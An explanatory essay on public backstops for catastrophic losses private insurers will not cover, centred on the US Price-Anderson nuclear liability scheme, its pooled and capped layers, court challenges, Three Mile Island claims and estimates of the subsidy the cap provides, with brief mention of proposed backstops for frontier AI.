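# Government backstops for catastrophes private insurers will not cover, from nuclear accidents and terrorism to pandemics and frontier AI

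## When private insurers cannot cover a loss, and what a government backstop does

A government backstop is a public commitment, in law or in practice, to pay losses above what private parties can or must pay. The United States has had one for nuclear power plants since 1957 and one for terrorism since 2002, and Britain set up one for terrorism in 1993. *Reinsurance for Catastrophes and Cataclysms* (Cutler and Zeckhauser, 1999) lists eight countries with public schemes covering natural disasters, war damage, riots or terrorism. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses from AI.

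Governments usually step in after private insurers have refused to cover a risk, or have offered to cover far less than the damage it could cause.

### Pooling, and where it fails

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses, each worth $300,000 and each with a 1-in-500 chance of burning down in a given year. It can expect 20 fires and $6 million of claims a year, or $600 a house. If the fires are independent, the yearly count will usually stay close to 20, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and an insurer with enough money to cover 34 fires would run short less than once in 500 years. This is an example of the law of large numbers. The more mutually independent risks a pool holds, the lower the variance of the average loss (Biener and Eling, 2012, *Insurability in Microinsurance Markets*).

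If each house instead has the same 1-in-500 chance of loss but a single hurricane destroys all 10,000 at once, expected claims are still $6 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 499 years out of 500 and owes $3 billion in the remaining year. Selling more policies on the same coast only makes that bill larger. In general, if each of *n* policies has a loss with variance σ², and any two losses have correlation ρ, the variance of the average loss is σ²[1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)ρ]. As the pool grows, this variance approaches ρσ² rather than zero. With a correlation of 0.01, a million policies spread risk no better than 100 independent ones. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, whom CSIS quotes, said insurers are cautious about AI because one provider's mistake could turn into 1,000 or 10,000 losses at the same time.

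The size of a loss is a separate obstacle. Insurers buy reinsurance to cover part of their own losses, and capacity is the largest loss that insurers and reinsurers together are willing and able to cover for a given risk. Building up reserves raises capacity slowly. Cutler and Zeckhauser calculated that an insurer saving for a loss ten times an ordinary year's claims would have to raise premiums by 50 percent for twenty years. If the disaster came in year seven, it would have about a third of the money. They also pointed out that losses large enough to ruin reinsurers are small relative to the capital markets. A $100 billion earthquake would have bankrupted a sizeable share of the reinsurance industry, but the loss equalled about 2 percent of the value of the New York Stock Exchange at the time. Insurers can draw on that capital through bonds and options that pay out after a catastrophe,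 although there was little trading in them then. A shortage of reinsurance capital is therefore a weaker case for a state backstop than it first appears, at least for hazards that investors can model.

Nobody knows how likely many catastrophes are. A premium has to cover the expected loss, the insurer's expenses, a margin for bad years and a further margin in case the estimate is wrong. When insurers have little experience of a risk, that last margin can far exceed the rest. In the 1990s the California Earthquake Authority, a public insurer, wanted cover for its losses between $7 billion and $8.5 billion. It put the chance of reaching that band at 1.2 percent, which implied a fair price of $18 million a year, and it paid Warren Buffett $161 million. Cutler and Zeckhauser took this as a sign that public bodies buy reinsurance badly, but the gap could also arise because a seller doubts an estimate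 that can't be tested. Sometimes insurers stop offering cover altogether, as insurers and reinsurers did for terrorism damage when terrorist bombs struck London in 1992.

Insurers commonly test a new risk against nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. Five are actuarial: losses should be random and independent, the largest possible loss should be bearable, the average loss should be moderate, losses should be frequent, and the buyer should not know much more about the risk than the seller. Two concern the market: the premium has to repay the insurer's costs and capital while remaining affordable to buyers, and both sides have to accept the limits on cover. The last two require the cover to be consistent with public policy and allowed by law. The list is a guide to judgment more than a set of thresholds. Kunreuther (1998), in *Insurability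 Conditions and the Supply of Coverage*, pointed out that companies supply cover only against risks they themselves view as insurable.

If a state promises to pay all losses above a certain amount, the largest loss facing a private insurer becomes bearable, and a private market may form for losses below that amount. However, the promise does not help the insurer judge how careful its customer is.

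### A loss as a tower of layers

Insurers divide a large loss into layers. Each layer is the part of the loss between two amounts, and one party or group pays for it. A company might buy $1.5 million of cover "in excess of" $500,000, so the seller pays for the part of a loss between $500,000 and $2 million. Insurers call the stack of layers a tower. The figures below are invented and describe an industry of 90 firms in which one firm has an accident that does $25 billion of harm.

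| Layer, from the bottom | Band of loss | Who pays | Share of a $25bn loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | $0 to $50m | The firm that had the accident | $50m |
| Insurance | $50m to $200m | Its insurer | $150m |
| Reinsurance | $200m to $1bn | The insurer's reinsurers | $800m |
| Industry pool | $1bn to $10bn | All 90 firms, up to $100m each | $9bn |
| State | Above $10bn | Taxpayers | $15bn |

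The retention is the first part of a loss, which the insured party bears before the next layer pays. The pool in this tower holds no money in advance. Its members owe a retrospective premium, which falls due only after one of them has a loss. This arrangement costs little in years without a loss, but it depends on 90 firms each being able to pay $100 million just after a disaster in their own industry.

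A liability cap is a legal limit on what the responsible party must pay, whatever the harm. A $10 billion cap would end the tower at the top of the pool, and either the state would pay the remaining $15 billion or the victims would go without it. In both cases, the law socializes the loss by moving it away from those who created the risk. Recoupment lets the state recover part of its payment through a surcharge on policyholders or the industry. If the state paid the $15 billion and recovered $6 billion, taxpayers would bear $9 billion, and the surcharge might fall on firms and customers with no connection to the accident.

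### The judgment-proof problem

Liability law is meant to give a firm reason to reduce the harm it risks by making it bear the expected cost. The firm's wealth limits this incentive. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a party will treat any liability larger than its assets as a penalty equal to its assets.

A firm worth $10 billion might run a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the firm can lose only its $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year. A precaution that halves the chance of disaster is worth $50 million a year to society and $5 million to the firm. If it costs $20 million a year, the firm will decline it.

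Let *x* be the cost of care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident given that care, *L* the harm and *y* the firm's assets. The best level of care for society minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. A risk-neutral firm instead minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*, so if *y* is a tenth of *L*, it gives accidents a tenth of the weight it should. The same error affects the decision to operate at all. Suppose an activity yields $40 million a year before accidents and causes expected accident losses of $100 million a year, of which the firm bears $10 million. The firm then expects to gain $30 million a year from an activity that causes society an expected net loss of $60 million.

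The firm's incentive depends somewhat on the liability rule. The calculation above assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than due care. If a court would accept the precaution as due care, adopting it eliminates the firm's entire $10 million expected loss rather than half, so the firm will spend up to $10 million on it. That is more than it would spend under strict liability, but still only a fifth of what the precaution is worth.

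Such a firm will not willingly insure itself either. Full cover at a fair price would cost $100 million a year, and nine-tenths of the premium would pay for damage the firm could never have paid for itself. The obvious remedy is compulsory insurance, and Shavell found that its effect on the firm's care depends on whether the insurer can observe that care. An insurer that can do so can halve the premium when the firm adopts the precaution, which makes the precaution worth the full $50 million to the firm. Otherwise the premium stays the same whatever the firm does. The firm then has nothing of its own at risk and takes no care, which is worse than if it had gone uninsured. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reached the same conclusion and added that such requirements may shut out firms that have few assets but whose activities are worthwhile.

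An insurance mandate also cannot require firms to buy more cover than insurers will sell. Shavell reviewed the alternatives, and each has a limitation. A minimum asset requirement excludes firms that could pay for the expected harm but not for an actual disaster. Making parent companies or shareholders liable helps to the extent that they have money and control the firm. Safety regulation is limited by what the regulator knows, and a firm that complies pays nothing for the remaining risk. Criminal penalties can deter managers who cannot be made to pay damages, but they are costly to impose.

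Shavell's model may overstate the problem for firms that expect large future profits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout 2025), written by an employee of a company that insures AI risks, describes work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric on this point. Owners of a bankrupt firm lose its future profits as well as its present assets, so they may take more care than the model predicts where liability is the main threat to the firm's survival. But if the $10 billion in the example is the firm's market value, it already includes those profits.

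### Moral hazard and charity hazard

Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will bear the loss. Insurers have long countered it by leaving customers a retention (a part of the loss they must bear themselves), setting risk-based premiums (prices that reflect each customer's own chance and size of loss), inspecting premises, attaching safety conditions to cover and refusing customers who will not meet them.

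The usual tower addresses moral hazard only at the bottom. The firm pays the first $50 million and, apart from its small share of the pool, has nothing directly at stake in whether an accident does $2 billion of harm or $20 billion. Zeckhauser (1996), in *Insurance and Catastrophes*, argued that this structure is wrong where the insured party's efforts do most to prevent the very large losses. In that case, even an insurer with unlimited money should keep the customer exposed when losses are high. Many backstops do the reverse because the industry asked for relief from the largest losses.

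Charity hazard is buying less insurance or taking less care because one expects public aid after a disaster. People can expect this aid even if no statute promises it because, as Trout observes, governments cannot credibly commit to leaving disaster victims without relief or to letting a critical industry fail. Governments often charge nothing for this unwritten cover, so a firm that understands this can treat the treasury as free insurance for its largest losses.

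The best argument for a formal scheme is that if the state will pay anyway, it does better to settle the terms beforehand and collect at least some money. Cutler and Zeckhauser made a similar argument, adding that buying cover in advance makes people aware of what their risks cost others. They also warned that where private insurance would have appeared without the government, the scheme may merely subsidize risky activity. Theory does not establish which effect is larger.

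### Four forms of backstop, and four questions to ask of each

The simplest form is a cap on liability. A cap costs the treasury nothing when it becomes law, which is much of its appeal to legislators, but it is a backstop only to the extent that the state pays victims what the firm no longer owes. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress capped the airlines' liability and created a public fund to compensate victims.

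A compulsory pool makes every firm in an industry help pay for the others' accidents, through contributions made in advance or premiums charged after an accident. The firms that profit from the activity then bear more of its losses, and each has some reason to care how its competitors behave. The Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents, combines a pool with a cap on liability.

Under public reinsurance, private companies sell the policies and the state covers their worst losses. Britain's terrorism scheme, Pool Re, charges insurers for this cover in advance, while the American scheme, under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, does not. A government can also rescue a company after a disaster without having set up a scheme beforehand. Japanese law placed no limit on the liability of the Fukushima nuclear plant's owner, and when the bill exceeded what the company could pay, the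 state used public money to keep it in business.

These forms overlap in practice, so the label is a poor guide to who bears the cost. It is more useful to ask who pays first, because that party loses money even in a small accident and has the most regular reason to prevent one. Who ultimately pays is often a separate question, because a treasury may advance billions and recover them later, or a company may pay claims with money the state has lent it.

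The third question is whether the price varies with the risk. If the $10 billion firm pays a flat $100 million a year, it faces the right cost for being in business but saves nothing by taking precautions. American deposit insurance charged every savings-and-loan institution the same rate, and Cutler and Zeckhauser found that this encouraged those near default to gamble. Trout makes a similar complaint about the American nuclear and terrorism backstops, which charge essentially flat rates. A harder question is whether anyone can price a tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss, well enough to improve on a flat rate. Pool Re's history bears on that question.

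Finally, a backstop can affect whether anyone with money at stake inspects the firm. An insurer can match a premium to a firm's risk only if someone checks how the firm trains its operators and maintains its equipment, and an insurer that would bear part of the loss has a reason to send an engineer. A public regulator may check just as closely, but it does not pay when it misses a problem. When the state has taken over most of the loss, the insurer also has less to lose by skipping inspections.

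## The Price-Anderson Act: pooled and capped liability for US nuclear accidents

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957. The Act limits what the American nuclear industry must pay the public after a reactor accident and arranges in advance for money up to that limit. The federal government originally promised most of the money, but since 1982 the owners of large reactors have promised nearly all of it, through a pool they pay into only after an accident. Nobody has a fixed duty to pay for damage above the limit.

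### The damage estimate and the 1957 terms

Nuclear power was a government monopoly until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own and run reactors under federal licence. But insurers would sell these companies only $60 million of liability cover. At hearings in 1956 and 1957, power companies and equipment makers told Congress that they would stay out of the business unless it limited their liability.

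The congressional committee on atomic energy asked how large a loss was possible. Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in 1957 in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740), which assumed a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock 2021) describes the worst case, in which the reactor suddenly lost its coolant and the emergency cooling and containment building both failed. Such an accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of property damage. Time magazine reported WASH-740's figure for injuries as 43,000.

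Under the 1957 terms, a reactor's owner bought $60 million of private insurance, the government promised to pay the next $500 million, and nobody in the industry was liable for anything above the combined $560 million. The private insurance would have covered less than 1 percent of the worst-case property damage, and the full $560 million would have covered 8 percent.

The commission polled experts and put the chance of this accident at about one in a million per reactor per year, while admitting that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude". At those odds, a $7 billion loss has an expected cost of $7,000 a year per reactor. When the commission tried again in 1964 and 1965, a contractor working from sparse operating data estimated that a major accident might happen as often as once in 500 years of reactor operation. Another method gave odds between one in 100 million and one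 in 10 quadrillion per year. For the same $7 billion loss, the expected cost ranged from $14 million a year to a tiny fraction of a cent, and an insurer could not have based a premium on such estimates. According to Wellock, the regulatory staff considered them useless, and the commission did not publish them.

### How the pool replaced the federal indemnity

*The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces how the government withdrew its indemnity for nuclear accidents. In 1965 Congress provided that every dollar of private cover above $60 million would reduce the federal indemnity by a dollar. The 1975 amendments made a larger change by adding a second layer of cover above each plant's own insurance. If an accident exhausted that insurance, every owner of a reactor with at least 100 megawatts of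 electric capacity would owe a retrospective premium of up to $5 million per reactor.

The liability limit stayed at $560 million, so each new reactor in the pool reduced the government's share by $5 million. When the Act came before the Supreme Court in 1978, Chief Justice Burger wrote that 63 reactors would contribute $315 million, private insurers $140 million and the government the remaining $105 million. In November 1982 the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor, bringing the pool to $400 million. Together with $160 million of private insurance, this reached the limit without any federal money.

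| Year | Private insurance | Reactor owners' pool | Federal indemnity | Limit on liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60m | None | $500m | $560m |
| 1978 | $140m | $315m | $105m | $560m |
| 1982 | $160m | $400m | None | $560m |
| 1988 | $200m | $7.14bn | None | $7.34bn |
| 2025 | $500m | $15.8bn | None | $16.3bn |

Congress relieved taxpayers of a liability by moving the cost to the industry, but this did nothing for potential victims. The limit stayed at $560 million while inflation cut its value by 70 percent, from about $5 billion in 1957 to $1.48 billion in 1982, in 2019 dollars.

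The 1988 amendments reversed that loss by raising the retrospective premium to $63 million per reactor and linking it to inflation. Arceneaux and colleagues describe the figure as a compromise between compensating victims and limiting the burden on the industry. Congress noted, among other comparisons, that $63 million was less than a third of the premiums an average utility would pay over a reactor's 40-year life.

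Almost all the growth in coverage since 1957 has come from the pool. The law requires each large plant to buy the most insurance available on reasonable terms, so the requirement depends on how much insurers will sell. That amount rose from $60 million in 1960 to $450 million in 2017, but in 2019 dollars it fell from $518 million to $469 million, despite about sixty years of operating experience.

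### Today's layers and a $60 billion accident

According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025), each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If damage to the public exceeds that, the owners owe up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors. The 95 include a unit at California's San Onofre plant that no longer operates but remains in the pool. If that still looks insufficient, the NRC can add a surcharge of up to 5 percent, or about $7.9 million per reactor.

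The pool is therefore worth $15.0 billion. The surcharge adds $0.75 billion and the insurance $0.5 billion, for a total of about $16.3 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives both this total and $15.5 billion, which excludes the surcharge. The NRC's figure of "more than $16 billion" includes it.

An accident that did $60 billion of damage to the public would use up every layer.

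| Layer | Who pays | Share of a $60bn loss |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | Private insurers | $0.5bn |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of 95 reactors | $15.0bn |
| Surcharge | The same owners | $0.75bn |
| Above the limit | Not assigned | $43.7bn |

A loss of this size is slightly above the range plant owners have modelled. Arceneaux and colleagues collected the owners' risk assessments, and the most extreme accident in each caused between $6.05 billion and $56.8 billion of economic damage outside the plant.

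In 1975 Congress promised to take whatever action it considered necessary after an accident that exceeded the limit, and in 1988 it set "full and prompt compensation" as the goal. The president would have to send Congress an estimate of the damage, a compensation plan and recommendations for funding it, but none of this commits anyone to pay. In a cost estimate printed in the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Price-Anderson Amendments Act of 2005* (2005), the Congressional Budget Office noted that any federal payment would require new legislation and that Congress could also charge the industry more. If Congress charged the industry for the missing $43.7 billion, each reactor's share would be about $460 million, almost three times what it already owed.

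The pool would also pay slowly. Owners would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so the 95 reactors would bring in about $2.3 billion a year, and collecting the full $158 million premium from each would take more than six years. To pay victims sooner, the NRC would ask Congress for an advance or borrow from the Treasury, then repay the money with interest from later premiums. If an owner cannot pay, the NRC can also guarantee the premium, with the plant and its revenues as security. The government therefore still backs the pool as a lender, though it no longer insures large reactors. How often it would have to lend depends on the owners' finances. Arceneaux and colleagues found that the companies they examined could afford between $20 million and $50 million a year in assessments, and that smaller companies and owners of several reactors might struggle to pay more.

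The limit applies to each nuclear incident, so the total available for an accident at several reactors depends on how many incidents it counts as. The Congressional Research Service calculates that releases from three reactors at one site would raise the limit to $47.8 billion, because the pool would pay once for each reactor. In that case, the unassigned part of a $60 billion loss would fall to $12.2 billion, but each owner's bill would triple.

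Like other insurance towers, this one leaves a reactor owner with little at stake in the larger losses. Suppose an accident at a company's only reactor does $10 billion of harm to the public. Insurers pay the first $500 million, and reactor owners split the other $9.5 billion equally, at $100 million per reactor. The company that had the accident pays $100 million, the same as any other company with one reactor.

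### What each side gave up

Under ordinary American law, victims of a reactor accident might have to sue the utility, the reactor's designer and the maker of a faulty valve, and prove which of them had been careless. Price-Anderson channels the obligation to pay to the plant's operator. The operator's insurance and the pool cover anyone who is legally liable, including suppliers and contractors, so victims need only bring their claims to the operator. This also protects the valve maker from the public's claims, even if the valve caused the accident. Every ordinary US property and liability policy excludes nuclear accidents, so people who live near a plant can't fall back on their own insurers.

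Since 1966 the operator has also had to waive most of its legal defences after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The NRC must find that the accident released substantial radiation beyond the site and caused substantial damage to people or property there. Claimants then have to show their injury or loss, its monetary value, and that the released radiation caused it. They do not have to show that anyone was at fault, and the operator cannot use the claimants' own conduct as a defence.

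Nearly every state has since adopted strict liability for such accidents, so the waiver matters less than it did. Causation can still be hard to prove, particularly for a cancer that appears decades later. The 1966 rule allowed the operator to reject claims brought more than ten years after an accident. Congress extended the limit to twenty years in 1975 and removed it in 1988, but claimants still have to sue within three years of discovering their injury and its cause.

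If claims seem likely to exceed the liability limit, a federal court takes control of the money. Before payments pass 15 percent of the limit, the court must approve a distribution plan that reserves funds for illnesses that have not yet appeared. This protects people who file claims later but slows payment to everyone else.

An environmental group, a labour union and people living near two nuclear plants that the utility Duke Power was building in the Carolinas challenged the liability limit. A federal district court ruled for them. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977) summarizes the court's reasoning that the Act permitted the destruction of property without compensation and irrationally placed the cost of accidents on a few citizens. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the ruling a year later in *Duke Power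 Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc* (1978). No justice voted to uphold the district court, although three of the nine would have resolved the case on procedural grounds.

The majority treated the limit as ordinary economic regulation, which a court should overturn only if it is arbitrary and irrational. Chief Justice Burger conceded that any ceiling would be arbitrary in one sense, because nobody could derive the right amount from such uncertain risks. He found $560 million acceptable because a larger accident was extremely unlikely and Congress had promised to act if one occurred. His reasoning relied considerably on that promise, although Congress had set aside no money to fulfill it.

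The district court had also found that the limit encouraged carelessness. Burger answered that it did not change how the government reviewed licences, and that an accident might well hurt the utility more than anyone else and could even bankrupt it. The risk of losing a plant worth billions gives a utility a strong reason to avoid a meltdown. But the utility loses the same plant whether its neighbours suffer $1 billion of damage or $50 billion, so this risk gives it little reason to spend money on limiting the harm once a meltdown begins.

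The court considered the exchange fair because of a version of the judgment-proof problem. It reasoned that a large accident might ruin a utility, so an assured fund that paid without proof of fault was a reasonable substitute for the right to sue. That reasoning supports having a fund, but it does not show that the industry could afford only $560 million. Ten years later Congress raised the limit thirteenfold, and the industry continued to operate.

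It is harder to establish whether utilities needed a limit at all. The district court found a "substantial likelihood" that Duke could not complete its plants without one, and the Supreme Court accepted this. But the finding rested largely on testimony by company officials, who had an interest in being protected. Critics call the limit a subsidy, and economists have tried to estimate its value.

### Three Mile Island and the record of claims

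On March 28, 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area, insurance adjusters were ready to pay. They advanced families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they did not use. Families sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They later settled a class action by residents for economic losses, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003.

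The insurers paid about $71 million in all, according to the NRC. Arceneaux and colleagues divide this into $42 million for claimants and $29 million for legal and other expenses. The NRC says the plant had $140 million of cover at the time, but the 2021 report gives the requirement as $160 million, the level it reached in the year of the accident. Either way, the payments were well within the first layer of cover.

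Three Mile Island remains the largest loss under the Act. Between 1957 and the end of 2018, insurers received claims for 243 alleged incidents and paid about $522 million in losses and expenses, including some under policies that the Act did not require. No accident has required reactor owners to pay the retrospective premiums. Supporters can therefore point out that the scheme has compensated people at negligible public cost. But the record covers only small accidents, so it does not show whether dozens of companies would pay $158 million per reactor after a disaster that might have closed some of their own plants.

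Cleaning up the reactor itself took about 12 years and cost $973 million, almost fourteen times what the insurers paid for liability. Price-Anderson does not cover the operator's own property, and the NRC worried that another company might be unable to afford such a cleanup. The NRC now requires each site to carry at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance to pay for stabilizing and decontaminating a damaged plant. This insurance also protects the public, because a bankrupt owner might otherwise leave the state to deal with a contaminated reactor.

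The average site paid about $1.5 million for its liability cover in 2025, or 0.3 percent of the $500 million that insurers would lose if a major accident exhausted the policy. A site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million. At that price, insurers would break even, before expenses or profit, if such a site had one full payout roughly every 450 years. In the much larger second layer, each reactor owes the same maximum regardless of its safety record.

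### Insurers, INPO and the inspection of plants

A single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, sells all the liability insurance in the first layer. Its members, American insurers and reinsurers, have shared the risk since the start because no one company would take it alone. The pool inspects the plants it covers and has good reason to, since an accident at one could cost it $500 million.

The more influential monitor, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island. It is an industry body that the nuclear utilities set up in 1979 to raise standards of plant operation, and it sends teams to examine its members' plants. Bill Lee, the president of Duke Power, later said the accident had taught his colleagues that complying with regulations did not necessarily make a plant safe, and that "we're all held hostage by the performance of the weakest among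 us", as quoted in NEI Insight (1999), a newsletter of the industry's trade association.

The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* comes from the same idea. The book describes in detail how American nuclear plants changed after the accident, and attributes a surprising share of the improvement to self-regulation. Rees calls the system communitarian because the companies share standards of conduct and hold one another to them, so a manager has to answer to people who run similar plants and know what good practice looks like.

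Some writers trace INPO to the liability pool. Devanney, an engineer who blogs about nuclear policy, argues that Price-Anderson had made the plants insurers of one another and that the industry realized this only after Three Mile Island. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to buy insurance. If so, INPO's inspections work partly as a condition of insurance, although membership is formally voluntary.

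The pool can't have been the whole reason, because the sums were too small. In 1979 an owner risked at most $5 million per reactor through the retrospective premium, while the cleanup at Three Mile Island was heading towards $1 billion. The utilities had much more to fear from the public and the regulator. Another meltdown anywhere could have led to costly new rules or closures everywhere, and that danger would have given the companies a shared interest in safety even without a liability law. The pool probably matters more today. A company with 20 reactors would now owe up to $3.2 billion after an accident at another company's plant, so it has a considerable financial reason to care how that plant is run.

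INPO also keeps its work confidential, a practice the consultancy StoneTurn discusses separately in its account of the industry's self-regulation. Operators may speak more freely about mistakes when neither regulators nor lawyers will read what they say. But confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to separate INPO's effect from that of the NRC, which also tightened its requirements after 1979.

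### The extension to 2065 and the treatment of small reactors

Price-Anderson has always had an expiry date, but it affects only new reactors. Reactors that the NRC has already brought into the scheme stay protected for as long as they operate. Congress originally set the act to expire after ten years and used later renewals to change the scheme. It created the pool in 1975, raised the premium in 1988 and increased the yearly payments in 2005.

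The Price-Anderson Act was due to expire at the end of 2025. *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that the NRC recommended renewing it for 10 years rather than the usual 20, mainly because companies were beginning to deploy new kinds of reactor. Congress instead extended it by 40 years, to December 31, 2065, in the Further Consolidated Appropriations Act of March 2024, which Morgan Lewis described as the change of a single number.

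Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act through a spending bill, though some accounts wrongly credit the ADVANCE Act, a nuclear licensing law that President Biden signed in July 2024. The mistake is understandable because the Senate's version of the ADVANCE Act had contained its own extension, to 2045, as the American Nuclear Society reported when Congress was about to vote on the spending bill. The spending bill contained a longer extension and became law first. Senate supporters of that extension welcomed the certainty it would give investors, but it also means that no deadline will force Congress to reconsider the terms for four decades.

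Those terms favor small reactors. Several reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts each at the same plant count as one in the pool if their combined capacity is no more than 1,300 megawatts. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of six 120-megawatt reactors, which together would owe at most $165.9 million after an accident elsewhere, including the surcharge. Six large reactors would owe $995.6 million.

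Reactors below 100 megawatts do not join the pool. They remain under something close to the 1957 arrangement, including the original $560 million limit. A formula based on capacity and the surrounding population sets their insurance at between $4.5 million and $74 million, and the federal government indemnifies them above that. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors in one pool of water. A single policy of up to $74 million would cover all six, although their combined capacity of 462 megawatts is well into the range of a large reactor. If an accident there did $560 million of damage, taxpayers would pay $486 million.

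This exception matters more as companies plan smaller plants. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) lists an 80-megawatt X-energy reactor in Texas and a 75-megawatt Oklo reactor in Idaho, both below the 100-megawatt threshold. TerraPower's 345-megawatt plant in Wyoming, which received its construction permit in March 2026, is above it. The NRC has issued new rules and proposals for licensing advanced reactors in response to the ADVANCE Act and to executive orders President Trump signed in May 2025, but only Congress can change the threshold, because it is part of the Price-Anderson statute. The NRC does set the insurance requirement for reactors below the threshold, and in early 2025 it was studying whether to raise the amount.

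## How large a subsidy the nuclear liability cap gives

Reactor owners pay nothing for their protection against damage above the Price-Anderson limit. The Congressional Research Service reports that critics say this distorts energy markets. The main American estimates of the subsidy range from $600,000 to $60 million per reactor per year. A German study of full insurance put the figure at €19.5 billion.

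### Expected damage above the limit

The subsidy is the expected cost of the damage the industry would not have to pay for. Let *p* be the chance that a reactor has a serious accident in a given year, *L* the loss to the public and *C* the cap. The yearly subsidy per reactor is *p* × E[max(*L* − *C*, 0)], where max(*L* − *C*, 0) is the part of the loss above the cap, or zero if the loss stays below it, and E is the average over the losses an accident might cause. An insurer with no expenses and no need for profit would charge this amount to cover losses above the cap.

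If every serious accident caused $100 billion of damage and the cap were $16 billion, roughly today's limit, $84 billion would go unpaid each time.

| Chance of an accident per reactor per year | Subsidy per reactor | Subsidy for 95 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $84,000 | $8m |
| 1 in 100,000 | $840,000 | $80m |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8.4m | $798m |

A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time produces about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so even $8.4 million comes to about 0.1 cent per kilowatt-hour.

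The subsidy rises in proportion to the chance of an accident, but it can change much faster than the size of the loss. With a $16 billion cap, reducing the damage from $100 billion to $20 billion reduces the unpaid part from $84 billion to $4 billion, so a loss one-fifth as large makes the subsidy 1/21 as large. There can also be a subsidy when the average loss is below the cap. If nine accidents in ten do $5 billion of damage and the tenth does $100 billion, the average loss is $14.5 billion, but the average unpaid amount is $8.4 billion.

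### Estimates from insurance premiums

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, tried to infer the risk from what insurers charged. They assumed that losses follow a log-logistic distribution, which allows a small chance of very large losses. They fitted its two parameters to the premium for the first $160 million of cover and an NRC estimate of the chance of a worst-case loss. The part of the distribution above the liability limit gave a subsidy of $60 million per reactor a year before 1982 and $22 million after Congress raised the limit to about $7 billion in 1988.

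Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment on that article, found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts as covering only accidents with total damage below $160 million. The insurers actually paid the first $160 million of any accident, however large. The premium therefore bought more cover than Dubin and Rothwell had assumed, which implied a lower risk. Correcting the mistake reduced the estimated subsidy to $13.3 million before the 1988 amendments and $2.3 million afterwards.

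Heyes and Liston-Heyes (2000), in *Capping Environmental Liability*, set out the method in more detail and applied it to the Darlington plant in Ontario, where Canadian law capped liability at C$75 million. The owner paid C$125,000 a year per reactor for insurance. They subtracted 30 percent for the insurer's overheads and profit and treated the remaining C$87,500 as the expected payout. Combining this with two assumed probabilities of a worst-case accident and five assumed loss sizes, they calculated subsidies ranging from C$0.67 million to C$208 million per reactor a year.

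These results do not fit the formula. For a C$10 billion worst case, raising the chance of an accident tenfold increased the subsidy only from C$14.7 million to C$16.3 million. A 1-in-a-million chance of C$100 billion of damage adds C$100,000 a year to expected damage, but the published subsidy for that case is C$115 million. Accidents of other sizes would have to account for nearly all of that subsidy, which is possible only if almost every accident above C$75 million causes close to C$100 billion of damage, or if a few cause many trillions.

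The fitting method may be responsible. Heyes and Liston-Heyes calculated the ratio between each of the two facts and the value their curve gave for it. They looked for a curve that made the product of the two ratios close to one, so a large error in one ratio could cancel a large error in the other. The American estimate has a similar problem. It assumes an 8 in 10 million chance of an accident that does at least $10 billion of damage. If the damage is exactly $10 billion, the part above a $7 billion cap has an expected cost of $2,400 a year, about a thousandth of the published $2.3 million.

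Heyes himself later called both American estimates "at best, unreliable and, at worst, deeply flawed" in the Cato Institute's magazine Regulation (2002). He objected that the method assumes insurers know the true risk and price it correctly, when he thought they were as ignorant as everyone else. He guessed that the subsidy was between 0.5 and 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $40 million to $2.4 billion a year for a 1,000-megawatt reactor, but he did not show how he derived that range. He also put the corrected estimate at 2 to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, although $2.3 million a year is only about 0.03 cents.

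### An engineering estimate and a German savings plan

The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, a chapter of its 2008 study of nuclear power, estimates the subsidy from engineering studies instead of premiums. Its analysts took the chance of fatal accidents from an NRC study of the Surry plant in Virginia. They inferred injuries and property damage from a Department of Energy model of a radioactive release at the Limerick plant near Philadelphia, and valued each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million. They estimated that catastrophic accidents had an expected cost of about $600,000 per reactor a year. The industry was then liable for about $10 billion, which they thought might already cover lesser accidents, so they used the $600,000 as the subsidy.

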